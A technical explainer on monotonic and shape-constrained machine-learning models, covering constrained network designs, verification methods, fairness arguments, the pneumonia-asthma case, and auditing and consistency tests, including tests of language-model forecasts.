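To keep g within its limit, training scales the weights down whenever they grow too large. Each layer has a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the weights leaving any one unit, and the layers' limits multiply to λ. For example, three layers with a limit of 2 each give λ = 8. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) explains why the limit on g must apply to each input's slope separately. If λ = 1 and the limit applied instead to the combined slope (the square root of the sum of the squared slopes), g could not have slope −1 in two inputs at once, because the combined slope would be about 1.41. The full network could then never be flat in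 both inputs at once.

ReLUs work badly under such a limit because they block part of the signal. Kitouni and colleagues instead use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within each group of units. Sorting moves values between units but passes on every change at full strength. With one way of scaling the weights, an earlier theorem about GroupSort implies that the design can approximate every monotonic function whose slopes stay within the limits. Nolte and colleagues had no such proof for the scaling rule described above, but they had not found a function it failed to fit.

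Kitouni and colleagues warn about inputs that depend on each other, which are another form of the complemented-input loophole. If x₂ always equals −x₁ and both are in the sum, the two linear terms cancel and leave only g, which may rise or fall.

### The LHCb trigger

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams developed their design for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. Its detector produces about 4 terabytes of data per second, but LHCb can store only about 10 gigabytes of that. Software called the trigger selects which collisions to keep in real time and permanently discards the rest. One of its main tasks is to find particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. These particles typically fly about a centimeter before they decay, and their decay products have high momentum perpendicular to the beam.

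An ordinary network trained on simulated collisions learned to reject candidates that decayed very far from the collision point. In the training data, extreme distances come more often from background, such as particles hitting the detector material, than from the particles of interest, so rejecting these candidates gives the best average performance. But physicists especially want to keep them, because an undiscovered long-lived particle could look like one, and a simulation can't include every undiscovered particle. Kitouni and colleagues therefore required the score to rise with both displacement and momentum.

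Their network for the first stage of the trigger had four inputs and three layers of 20 units, and it ran four times faster than the baseline decision-tree model. In a simplified version with two inputs, requiring monotonicity meant losing a few percent of the wanted decays overall, but the share kept hardly varied with lifetime except for the shortest-lived particles. Decision trees with a monotonicity constraint also kept a nearly constant share, but their jagged boundary between keeping and rejecting complicates later measurements. LHCb chose the network as its primary selection algorithm for Run 3, and Nolte and colleagues report that it was being used to collect data in 2022.

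The limit on the slope also keeps small drifts in the detector's readings from changing the score much.

LHCb also uses these networks in the second stage of its trigger, where they replace the decision trees of earlier runs (*Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, 2023). In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) tested one on simulated decays of a type absent from its training data. It kept more of the most displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, but the share it kept still fell at the largest distances. Only four of its nine inputs were constrained to be monotonic, and the values of the other five look more like background when a particle flies far. The guarantee holds only between candidates with the same values for those five inputs, and candidates with different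 flight distances usually differ in several of them.

### Monotonic curves on every connection

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) have a learned curve on each connection, where an ordinary network has a single weight. People can plot and inspect each curve. *MonoKAN*, by Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, makes a KAN monotonic in chosen inputs by using monotonic curves for those inputs and combining them with positive weights.

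Each curve consists of cubic pieces joined at points called knots. The heights and slopes at a piece's two ends determine its shape. Rising heights and positive slopes at the knots are necessary for the curve to keep rising, but it can still fall between knots. For example, a piece that goes from height 0 at x = 0 to height 1 at x = 1, with slope 4 at both ends, climbs to 0.56 at x = 1/3, drops to 0.44 at x = 2/3, and climbs again to 1.

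MonoKAN prevents this with a condition from 1980. It uses the ratio of each end slope to the piece's average slope. If the squares of the two ratios add up to at most 9, the piece never falls. The total for the piece above is 32, but end slopes of 2 would give 8 and meet the condition. Polo-Molina and colleagues prove that MonoKAN's conditions make the whole network monotonic in the chosen inputs across the entire input space.

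Ordinary training steps can break MonoKAN's conditions, so it has to keep correcting its parameters. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) avoids this by using a different type of curve, whose shape depends on a list of numbers. The curve always rises if each number is larger than the one before. The program computes the list as c, c + eᵘ, c + eᵘ + eᵛ and so on. Exponentials are positive, so the list rises whatever values training gives to c, u and v. Krasnov and colleagues define their networks for inputs between −1 and 1. Lattice models, another family that is monotonic by construction, interpolate between values stored on a grid.

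### Training first and proving afterwards

A builder can also train an ordinary network and deal with monotonicity separately. The easiest way is a soft constraint, which penalizes violations at sampled points, but the network's output can still fall between those points, as with the cubic piece above. Tan (2026) writes in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* that the remaining violations depend on the input and are difficult to audit.

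*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset about people arrested in Florida. The task is to predict whether a person will offend again, and the predicted risk should rise with each of four counts of past offenses. A network trained with a penalty looked monotonic for one person when the researchers varied each count separately. But when they changed several counts at once, they found a record with counts no higher than that person's, and everything else the same, that received a higher risk.

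The method in that paper proves that no such pair exists. A ReLU is either on or off, and the pattern of on and off determines the slope of a ReLU network. Consider

f(x) = 2 relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

With both ReLUs off, the slope is 0. With only the first on, it is 2, and with both on, it is 1. With only the second on, it would be −1, but that can't happen, because x − 1 can't be positive while x is negative. So f is monotonic despite its negative weight. A proof of monotonicity therefore has to establish which on/off patterns inputs can produce. The method encodes this as a mixed integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers (here, 0 for off and 1 for on). A standard solver searches for the smallest slope over the chosen inputs. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotonic on those inputs.

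The proof holds only within a box, meaning a fixed range for each input. The solver doesn't need the exact minimum if it can prove a lower bound of at least zero. For two-layer networks with 100 units in the first layer, verification took less than four seconds, but problems with around 1,000 whole-number variables are generally too large to solve exactly. The paper therefore splits a deep network into two-layer blocks and proves each block monotonic. This is sufficient to prove the whole network monotonic but stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotonic even if some of its blocks are not. When a proof fails, training resumes with a heavier penalty.

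Networks trained this way can be monotonic even when the signs of their weights don't show it. In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotonic input to the output had a negative product of weights, so an auditor who checked only the signs would have had to reject it.

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) corrects a network's predictions without changing the network. Suppose the network prices a house with three rooms at $260,000 and an otherwise identical one with four at $240,000. To price the larger house, the program searches all houses with four rooms or fewer and the same other features, and returns the highest price the network gives any of them. If no smaller house is priced above $260,000, the four-room house is now priced at $260,000 too. This rule, called the upper envelope, is always monotonic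 because the search for four rooms includes every house in the search for three, so the highest price can't be lower. With several monotonic inputs, the search must vary them all together, because separate searches can leave violations.

The search uses a solver that handles logical conditions and linear inequalities. The guarantee covers every input within fixed ranges, but only when the network runs with the solver. Without it, the network makes its original predictions, including the violations. These can be common, and in an ordinary network that predicted cars' fuel economy, up to half of the examples had a counterexample. On other datasets the share reached 98%. Correcting a prediction took up to a few extra seconds, and longer for larger networks. Looking for the worst violation anywhere in the network, for a single input, took 48 minutes.

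Sivaraman and colleagues also feed counterexamples back into training. This reduces violations but guarantees nothing unless the envelope is used as well.

A proof of monotonicity made after training applies to one set of weights, so it must be redone whenever the network is retrained. A network that is monotonic by construction stays monotonic through retraining. It can also stay monotonic when dropout switches off random units to estimate a prediction's uncertainty, which creates a slightly different network each time. Tan tested this for a design that scores credit risk from a series of past exposures. The constrained model had no violations in any of the random versions, while models trained with penalties had some.

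## Constraints on shape beyond direction

A monotonic program can still score answers oddly. If the teacher's program gives 0 points for up to four correct claims and 10 points for five or more, the score never falls as claims rise, but the fifth claim earns all the points. Milder jumps appear in real models. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia. The predicted risk rises with age but jumps at 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance may explain the jump at 67. The one at 86 may be an artifact, or doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. A monotonicity constraint would leave both jumps in place because they are in the permitted direction. In *GAM Changer*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) present an editor that lets doctors redraw such a risk curve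 by hand, for example so that risk rises gradually from 81 to 87.

Concavity, or diminishing returns, requires that each equal step up in an input add no more than the step before it:

f(x + 2d) − f(x + d) ≤ f(x + d) − f(x), for every x and every d > 0

This rules out the jump at five claims, because the fifth claim adds 10 points after the fourth added none. It still allows a program to give all 10 points for the first claim. A slope limit prevents that:

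f(x + d) − f(x) ≤ L × d, for every x and every d > 0

With L = 2, no single claim can add more than two points. A designer can also set a minimum steepness. For example, a rule that each error must lower the score by at least half a point would have kept the teacher's constrained fit from giving errors no penalty. *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials* (Curmei and Hall, 2020) fits polynomials under slope limits that hold within a fixed range for each input.

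If raising an input lowers the output, diminishing returns mean that the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2020) gives the example of a program that recommends coffee shops, where each extra kilometer of distance should lower a shop's score less than the one before.

### One curve for each input

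These constraints are easiest to impose on an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = constant + f₁(claims) + f₂(errors) + f₃(length)

Builders often make each curve out of straight pieces that meet at knots. The curve never falls if each knot is at least as high as the one before. It is concave if each piece's slope is no greater than that of the piece before, and it obeys a slope limit if every piece does. Training can enforce all of these constraints exactly, since they are inequalities between a few stored numbers. A straight piece can't dip between its ends, whereas MonoKAN's cubic pieces could.

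An additive model can't make the effect of one input depend on another, so builders often add terms for pairs of inputs. The pneumonia model has ten such terms, including one for age and cancer. A pair term can undo a monotonic curve. For example, x − 2xz combines a rising curve, x, with a pair term, and the total falls as x rises whenever z is above 0.5. A guarantee therefore has to cover the curve and the pair terms together. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) describes a method that makes the total monotonic, but leaves open whether the separate curve should be monotonic too. If it isn't, people who read the model one curve at a time could see a falling curve for an input whose total effect always rises.

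### When one input should matter more than another

A lender may know that one kind of missed payment is worse than another without knowing by how much. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, define two versions of this requirement. Let r be the number of payments a borrower missed in the last two years, o the number missed before that, and p(r, o) the predicted risk of default. Weak pairwise monotonicity compares the two only when the counts are equal:

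p(r + c, o) ≥ p(r, o + c), whenever r = o and c > 0

If a borrower has one recent missed payment and one old one, another recent one must raise the risk at least as much as another old one. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires this however many of each the borrower already has. Chen and Ye think this is too strict here, because for a borrower with six recent missed payments and no old ones, a seventh recent one may be less informative than a first old one. They do want the strong version for how late a payment is, since a payment 90 days late should always count at least as much as one 30 days late.

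Additive models handle the weak version well and the strong version badly. Chen and Ye fitted one to a public credit dataset, with the weak constraint in place. It adds these amounts to a borrower's risk:

| Number of late payments | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | 90+ days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower with one late payment of each kind has a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the borrower leaves the 30-day payment unpaid for another month, it moves into the middle column and the total falls to 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so paying later improves the borrower's credit score.

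This happens because the first late payment of each kind adds the most. A second late payment in the middle column adds only 0.3, while a first one in the left column adds 0.8. An additive model satisfies the strong version only if the flattest part of the more serious input's curve is at least as steep as the steepest part of the less serious input's curve. If the more serious input's curve levels off anywhere, the less serious input's curve must be flat everywhere.

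Chen and Ye therefore replace the three curves with one joint function of all three counts. With this function, the same delay raises the borrower's total from 3.1 to 3.2. The constraint still permits ties. For a borrower with no other late payments, the joint function gives 1.7 whether a payment is 30–59 or 60–89 days late. Chen and Ye enforce the rule with penalties at a grid of points and note that no certificate is available yet, so the rule remains a soft constraint for continuous inputs.

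Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, call the strong version monotonic dominance and also found it too restrictive in practice. Their alternative, range dominance, requires that moving the more important input from its minimum to its maximum change the output at least as much as doing the same with the other input. This is easier to satisfy, but it wouldn't fix the credit model, because the total increases in the table's three columns (1.0, 1.7 and 2.2) are already in the right order and the borrower still gains by waiting.

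### A lattice by hand

A lattice is a table of stored outputs with a rule for filling in the values between them. In a calibrated lattice, the design from *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, a learned curve first converts each input to a number between 0 and 1. The lattice then stores one output for every combination of lowest and highest values. Suppose a program rates coffee shops by their average review score, x, and their number of reviews, y:

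| | Low score (x = 0) | High score (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Few reviews (y = 0) | 3 | 5 |
| Many reviews (y = 1) | 1 | 9 |

For a shop with x = 0.5 and y = 0.25, we first go halfway along each row, which gives 4 in the top row and 5 in the bottom row. We then go a quarter of the way from 4 to 5, which gives 4.25. The general formula weights each corner by how close the shop is to it:

f(x, y) = 3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 5x(1 − y) + 1(1 − x)y + 9xy

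The slope in x is (5 − 3)(1 − y) + (9 − 1)y. This is a weighted average of the differences along the two rows, so it can't be negative if neither difference is. If one difference were negative, the output would fall along that row. The lattice is therefore monotonic in x exactly when 5 ≥ 3 and 9 ≥ 1, and both hold. For y, the conditions are 1 ≥ 3 and 9 ≥ 5, and the first fails. The slope in y is −2 + 6x, so more reviews lower the rating of any shop with x below one third.

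That may be what the designer wants, because many bad reviews are stronger evidence of a bad shop than a few. Google's blog post proposes that the recommendation should rise with the review score "and maybe also with number of reviews". Forcing it to rise with the number of reviews would require changing the corner values until the 1 was at least as large as the 3. A better rule for this case is that the review score should matter more when there are more reviews. Gupta and colleagues call this an Edgeworth constraint, after a concept in economics, and found it the most broadly useful of the two-input constraints they tried. Here it requires a single inequality, 9 − 1 ≥ 5 − 3.

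Concavity can come from the learned curves. With two stored values per input, the lattice's output follows a straight line as one converted input changes and the others stay fixed. If that line rises and the curve that converts the input is concave, the combined effect is concave. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, show that lattice models can combine monotonicity with concavity or convexity for any chosen set of inputs.

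The drawback of lattices is their size. A lattice with D inputs has 2ᴰ corners and needs D × 2ᴰ⁻¹ inequalities to be monotonic in all of them. For 16 inputs, that is 65,536 corners and 524,288 inequalities. Builders therefore add up many small lattices, each using only some of the inputs. Gupta and colleagues used 50 lattices with 6 to 10 inputs each for a problem with 19 inputs. In 2017, You and colleagues introduced deep lattice networks, which stack layers of curves and lattices. Stacking preserves monotonicity but not every other constraint. For example, adding another monotonic layer can break an Edgeworth constraint.

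### Directions as duties

People usually fix a direction because they know something about the world, such as that more distant coffee shops are less convenient. Wang and Gupta (2020) argue in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* that some constraints express duties instead. They discuss the duties never to penalize people for good attributes and to favor the less fortunate. They treat both as prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that hold unless a stronger one overrides them.

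The first models predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam from their college grades and their score on the law school admission test (LSAT). An ordinary neural network sometimes predicted a lower chance of passing for students with better grades. A school using it to choose among applicants with an LSAT score of 15 would favor a grade average of 2.7 over one of 3.5. In data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users, an unconstrained additive model predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind on their bills than among people two or three months behind. Only 122 people in the dataset were three or more months behind, so the model fit noise. Monotonicity constraints removed both patterns. Test accuracy barely changed, except in the largest credit model, where it fell by about one percentage point.

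A real pattern in the data, as well as noise, can make a model prefer a lower grade. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. Many excellent students would then have a 2.7, and a model that preferred 2.7 to 3.5 could be right on average. A constraint against this preference would be a mistake if it were based on knowledge of the world, but would still apply if it were based on duty. It would also hurt the university's graduates, because the model could no longer take their real ability into account. A better remedy is to add the university as an input, so that the model compares grades only within each university. Wang and Gupta accept that how well the constraint fulfils the duty depends on the model's inputs, and that an input correlated with the constrained one can reintroduce the forbidden penalty.

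A duty toward individuals also doesn't guarantee fair results for groups. Suppose a program favors poorer schools in each of two states, funding 30% of poorer schools and 20% of richer schools in the first, and 80% and 70% in the second. If nine in ten poorer schools are in the first state and nine in ten richer schools are in the second, the program funds 35% of poorer schools overall and 65% of richer ones. Wang and Gupta prove an upper limit on this kind of reversal, which depends on how differently the two groups are distributed. In this example, the limit allows the richer schools' rate to be up to nine times the poorer schools' rate, which rules nothing out because nine times 35% is more than 100%. The constraint worked better on real data from a website where teachers ask for project funding. With all 28 inputs, the largest gap in favor of less poor schools shrank from 0.75 to 0.26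 percentage points.

The argument is harder to apply when people disagree about the direction. The *Monotonic* tutorial for YDF, a machine learning library, makes predicted income rise with age, although earnings often peak in middle age. A practitioner in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) expected insurance claims to be high for children and the elderly and lower in between, and wanted to constrain predictions to fall with age among the young and rise with age among the old. Sometimes the direction depends on the purpose. Wang and Gupta cite the norm that a court shouldn't punish a juvenile more harshly than an adult for the same crime, but car insurers charge young drivers more.

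Duties can also conflict. Suppose one constraint favors applicants with better grades and another favors poorer applicants. Together they do not rank a richer applicant with better grades against a poorer one with worse grades, so the ranking depends on the fit to past data. The constraints encode each duty but not how to weigh one against the other, which is often what people disagree about most.

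### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A simpler system, which learned readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

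The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, a weighted sum that people can read. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from the same project. The model again lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. It also did so for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

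If the original team had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the constraint would have prevented the most obvious harm. Doctors could have supplied it without seeing any data. Chen and Ye report a similar case with 299 heart failure patients, in which an unconstrained additive model linked high blood pressure and diabetes to better survival, and constraints removed the pattern. For a neural network that nobody can interpret, a constraint may be the only protection against an error that people anticipate.

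But the correction would have been incomplete. In a logistic regression, the best fit under this constraint sets the weight on asthma to zero. The model would then predict the same risk for asthmatics as for otherwise identical patients, although untreated asthmatics are in much greater danger. Their risk can't be estimated from the data because doctors rarely left such patients untreated, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting the necessary data would be unethical.

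The constraint could also have hidden the problem. In Garve's *Monotone models*, a public discussion about the additive-model library InterpretML, Caruana describes a dataset with two copies of the same input. If the builder constrains only one copy, training uses the other to undo the constraint, so the constrained curve looks correct but the model behaves as before. The pneumonia data had no exact copy of asthma, but it included wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could carry part of the same effect without it showing in the asthma curve.

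For this reason, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation advises against constraints during training, warning that they may end up "potentially obscuring any monotonic violations". It recommends training without constraints, inspecting the curves, and then editing them. Isotonic regression can do this editing automatically, making the smallest change to a curve (measured by squared differences) that stops it from moving in the wrong direction. If risk should rise with age but falls from 0.36 to 0.32 between two equally large age groups, both become 0.34. For a yes-or-no input such as asthma, this again leaves the input with no effect, so a doctor who wants a positive effect has to draw it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, also advises against deleting suspicious inputs before training, and recommends letting the model "become as biased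 as it can be" so that people can see the bias and remove it.

Some users of the library disagreed. Garve argued that constraints should be applied during training, because editing a model afterwards only alters what it has learned, and that users should deal with correlated inputs themselves. Another user, who worked in a regulated field, needed the model to be monotonic in every input, and Caruana agreed that constraints during training were the best way to achieve that. The developers eventually added training constraints, but recommend them only for investigation or when the builder is certain of the underlying relation, as in some physical systems.

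Asthma doesn't meet that standard, even though it is dangerous. Doctors know how asthma affects an untreated patient, but the data recorded deaths after treatment. Caruana notes that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, which needs to predict outcomes under the care patients actually receive. Constraining asthma would make the insurer's predictions worse. The hospital needs asthma to raise the predicted risk, but it also needs to know that treatment has distorted its data, because the same distortion may affect chest pain and other inputs that nobody thought to constrain. A builder can train the model with and without the constraint and compare the two to see where the constraint conflicts with the data.

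## What an auditor can check

An auditor can find the highest and lowest outputs of a monotonic model over a whole range of inputs by running it twice. Suppose the teacher's program, for answers of a fixed length, computes

score = 2 × min(claims, 4) − errors

and the auditor wants to know what scores it can give to answers with 2 to 5 correct claims and 0 to 3 errors. The worst such answer has 2 claims and 3 errors and scores 1. The best has 5 claims and no errors and scores 8. Every other answer in the range is at least as good as the worst and at most as good as the best, so its score lies between 1 and 8. If we picture the range as a box, the extreme outputs lie at two opposite corners.

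This saves little work here, because there are only 16 combinations to try. Ten inputs with four values each have 1,048,576 combinations, but an auditor still needs only two runs to find a monotonic model's highest and lowest outputs. If the model isn't monotonic, those outputs can occur anywhere in the input ranges.

The two corners also bound the effect of mistakes in the feature map. Suppose the program may miscount claims and errors by one each. An answer that it reads as 3 claims and 1 error scores 5, but the correct score could be anywhere from 2 (for 2 claims and 2 errors) to 8 (for 4 claims and no errors).

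The bound applies only to the monotonic inputs. If length is free, the auditor must either fix it or search over lengths and run both corners at each one. The bound can also be loose when inputs depend on each other. The exclusive-or network described earlier receives a, b and their negations. It outputs 0 when all four inputs are 0 and 2 when all four are 1, so the bound is 0 to 2. But a and not-a are never both 1, and the actual outputs are only 0 or 1.

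### Finding the reason for a decision

One precise way to explain a decision is to give a sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any input from the set would break the guarantee. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find a minimal sufficient reason for any monotonic classifier (a model that outputs a category) by running the classifier twice per input. The method doesn't need access to the weights.

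Their example is a program that grades students from four marks between 0 and 10:

score = max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project)

The minimum score is 9 for an A, 7 for a B, 5 for a C, 4 for a D and 2 for an E. The project is optional and counts as 0 if the student skips it. A student with 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and no project scores 9.5 and gets an A.

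The algorithm tests the inputs one at a time. It makes two copies of the student and sets the input to 0 in one and to 10 in the other. If both copies get an A, every value in between also gives an A by the two-corner bound, so the input stays free. If the grades differ, the algorithm restores the input's real value and adds the input to the reason.

| Input tested | Low copy (quiz, exam, homework, project) | Grade | High copy | Grade | Result |
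|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0, 10, 5, 0 | C | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | Part of the reason |
| Exam | 10, 0, 5, 0 | E | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | Part of the reason |
| Homework | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 0 | A | Free |
| Project | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | A | Free |

After eight runs, the algorithm finds that the reason is the student's scores of 10 on the quiz and 10 on the exam. One pass is enough because freeing more inputs only makes the box larger, so an input that the algorithm had to keep early on must still be kept at the end.

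Someone with a bad grade may care more about what could change it. A second algorithm in the same paper finds a contrastive reason, which is a minimal set of inputs that could change the decision. It starts with every input free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if the two corners still give different grades. For the student above, it returns the exam alone, because a low enough exam mark would bring the grade below an A.

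A decision can have several minimal reasons, and the order of testing determines which one the algorithm finds. Suppose the same student also got 10 on the project. If the algorithm tests the project last, it frees the other three marks, because the project secures an A by itself, and gives the project as the reason. If it tests the project first, it frees the project and again gives the quiz and the exam as the reason. Both reasons are correct, but whoever sets the order can choose which one the student sees. An auditor could ask for the full list, but producing it can take a very long time, even for a monotonic classifier. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that deciding whether a decision based on N inputs has more than N/2 minimal reasons is NP-complete.

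### Why this is harder for other networks

The same one-input-at-a-time procedure would work for any classifier if the auditor could check whether a set of inputs is sufficient. With a monotone model, that check takes only two runs. For ordinary networks with several layers, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that it is co-NP-complete, like the check for monotonicity. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder. For a single perceptron, checking sufficiency and finding the smallest sufficient reason are both quick.

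Accepting a reason that is only close to the smallest doesn't make the search much easier. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for ReLU networks with n inputs, finding a reason within a factor of nearly √n of the smallest is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Contrastive reasons can also be hard to find. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find even a minimal one for every neural network or tree ensemble when the alternative input values come from a dataset.

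These are worst-case results, and a minimal reason is a weaker goal than a smallest one, but the contrast with monotonic models is still large. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) traces the fast computation of minimal reasons for monotonic models to work by Goldsmith and others in 2005. The paper also extends the result to reasons that guarantee the decision with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for models where one can quickly count the ways of filling in the missing inputs that give a yes.

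For other classifiers, practitioners often use tools that estimate reasons by sampling. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their algorithm with Anchor, one of these tools, on two monotonic classifiers.

| Dataset | Cases | Classifier runs, Anchor | Classifier runs, monotonic algorithm | Anchor reasons that fail for some input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy risk | 39 | 1,217 | 24 | 64.1% |
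| Diabetes (Pima) | 69 | 2,967 | 16 | 18.8% |

The reasons from the two methods were about equally long, so the guarantee did not make them harder to read. The time needed to explain a prediction depends almost entirely on the classifier. Marques-Silva and colleagues applied their algorithm to the solver-based method of Sivaraman and colleagues, which has to run a search to make each prediction, and explaining the predicted fuel economy of one car took 106 seconds on average.

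Monotonicity also affects which decisions have a short reason. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a program that decides whether a social network contains a large group of people who all know one another. When the program answers yes, the group is a sufficient reason, because adding friendships can't change the answer. A no answer depends on friendships being absent throughout the network, which no part of the network can show.

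All of these shortcuts depend on the model being monotonic. If it isn't, inputs between two corners with the same grade may get a different grade.

### Testing monotonicity with queries alone

An outside auditor often can't see the weights and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Suppose a lender's model takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, each coded so that yes is favorable, and either approves or refuses. There are 1,048,576 possible applicants and 10,485,760 pairs who differ in exactly one input. The model is monotonic if and only if there is no such pair in which it refuses the applicant with a yes for that input and approves the one with a no.

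Checking every pair is feasible with 20 inputs but not with 100. In 1998, Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron introduced a method that checks fewer pairs, as *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity* (2015) recounts. Their edge tester picks pairs at random and rejects the model only if it finds one out of order, so it never rejects a monotonic model. Its chance of detecting a non-monotonic model depends on how far the model is from monotonic. A model is ε-far from monotonic if making it monotonic would require changing its output for at least a fraction ε of all possible inputs.

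A model that is far from monotonic must have many pairs out of order. We can show this by repairing the model one input at a time, swapping the two outputs of each pair that is out of order in that input. These swaps never increase the number of pairs out of order in any other input, so the model is monotonic once we have repaired all n inputs. If V pairs were out of order at the start, the repair changes at most 2V outputs. If the model is ε-far from monotonic, 2V must therefore be at least ε × 2ⁿ. There are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs in total, so at least a fraction ε/n of them are out of order.

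With n = 20 inputs and ε = 5%, at least one pair in 400 is out of order, so 440 random pairs have at least a two-thirds chance of including an out-of-order pair. The number of pairs the tester needs grows in proportion to n/ε.

Later testers also compare inputs that differ in many entries at once, and they need only about √n queries for a fixed ε. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* that no tester can do much better, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. When each input has 10,000 entries, √n is 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their proof builds on earlier constructions that divide the possible inputs into a huge number of regions. Within each region, the output depends on one secret entry, and it moves either in the right direction in every region or in the wrong direction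 in every region. A tester can tell these two cases apart only if it happens to query two inputs in the same region that differ in that region's secret entry.

A model that passes such a test probably has few violations, but it may still have some. For example, a model could approve everyone except the strongest applicant, the one with all 20 favorable attributes, and have only 20 of its 10,485,760 pairs out of order. A check of 440 random pairs would find one of them less than once in a thousand tries, so a builder could easily hide such a violation on purpose.

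The test also gives equal weight to every combination of inputs, however rare in practice. If all real applicants fall within 1% of the combinations, a model could violate monotonicity for all of them and still be within 1% of monotonic. An auditor can reduce this problem by drawing pairs from real applications, but the standard guarantee then no longer applies.

### Consistency checks on language models

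Auditors can apply the same idea to language models, which aren't built to be monotonic. The correct answers to some questions must follow a certain order. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this to look for mistakes without knowing the correct answers. For example, the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest by 2036 can't be lower than the number by 2032. If a model forecasts a lower number for 2036, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

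One test of monotonicity in language models used 50 questions, each asking for forecasts for five years between 2025 and 2040. The violation score for each question ranged from 0, if the five forecasts were in the right order, to 1, if they were exactly reversed. GPT-3.5-turbo scored above 0.2 on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. These percentages leave out small violations, since swapping two neighboring forecasts gives a score of 0.05.

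Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release suspects on bail, using records from the COMPAS data. For each of 1,560 suspects, they created ten variants with a better or worse criminal record and left everything else the same. In 78 cases (5%), the model was more lenient when the record was worse. Only 10 of these were reversals between yes and no. In the others, one of the answers was "undecided". Fluri and colleagues think the rate was lower than in forecasting because each record contained only a few facts, which makes it easier to follow a simple rule.

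Random checks like these can miss rare failures. Fluri and colleagues tested a chess program for a different kind of consistency, whether it rated equivalent positions equally. A search that deliberately looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

Newer models still fail some checks of this kind. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pairs of events where the first implies the second, so the first can't be more likely. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 27% of pairs based on prediction-market questions and 18% of pairs based on news articles. An inconsistency counted as a failure only if it was at least about as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. Adjusting a model's forecasts to pass one check did not reliably help it pass others.

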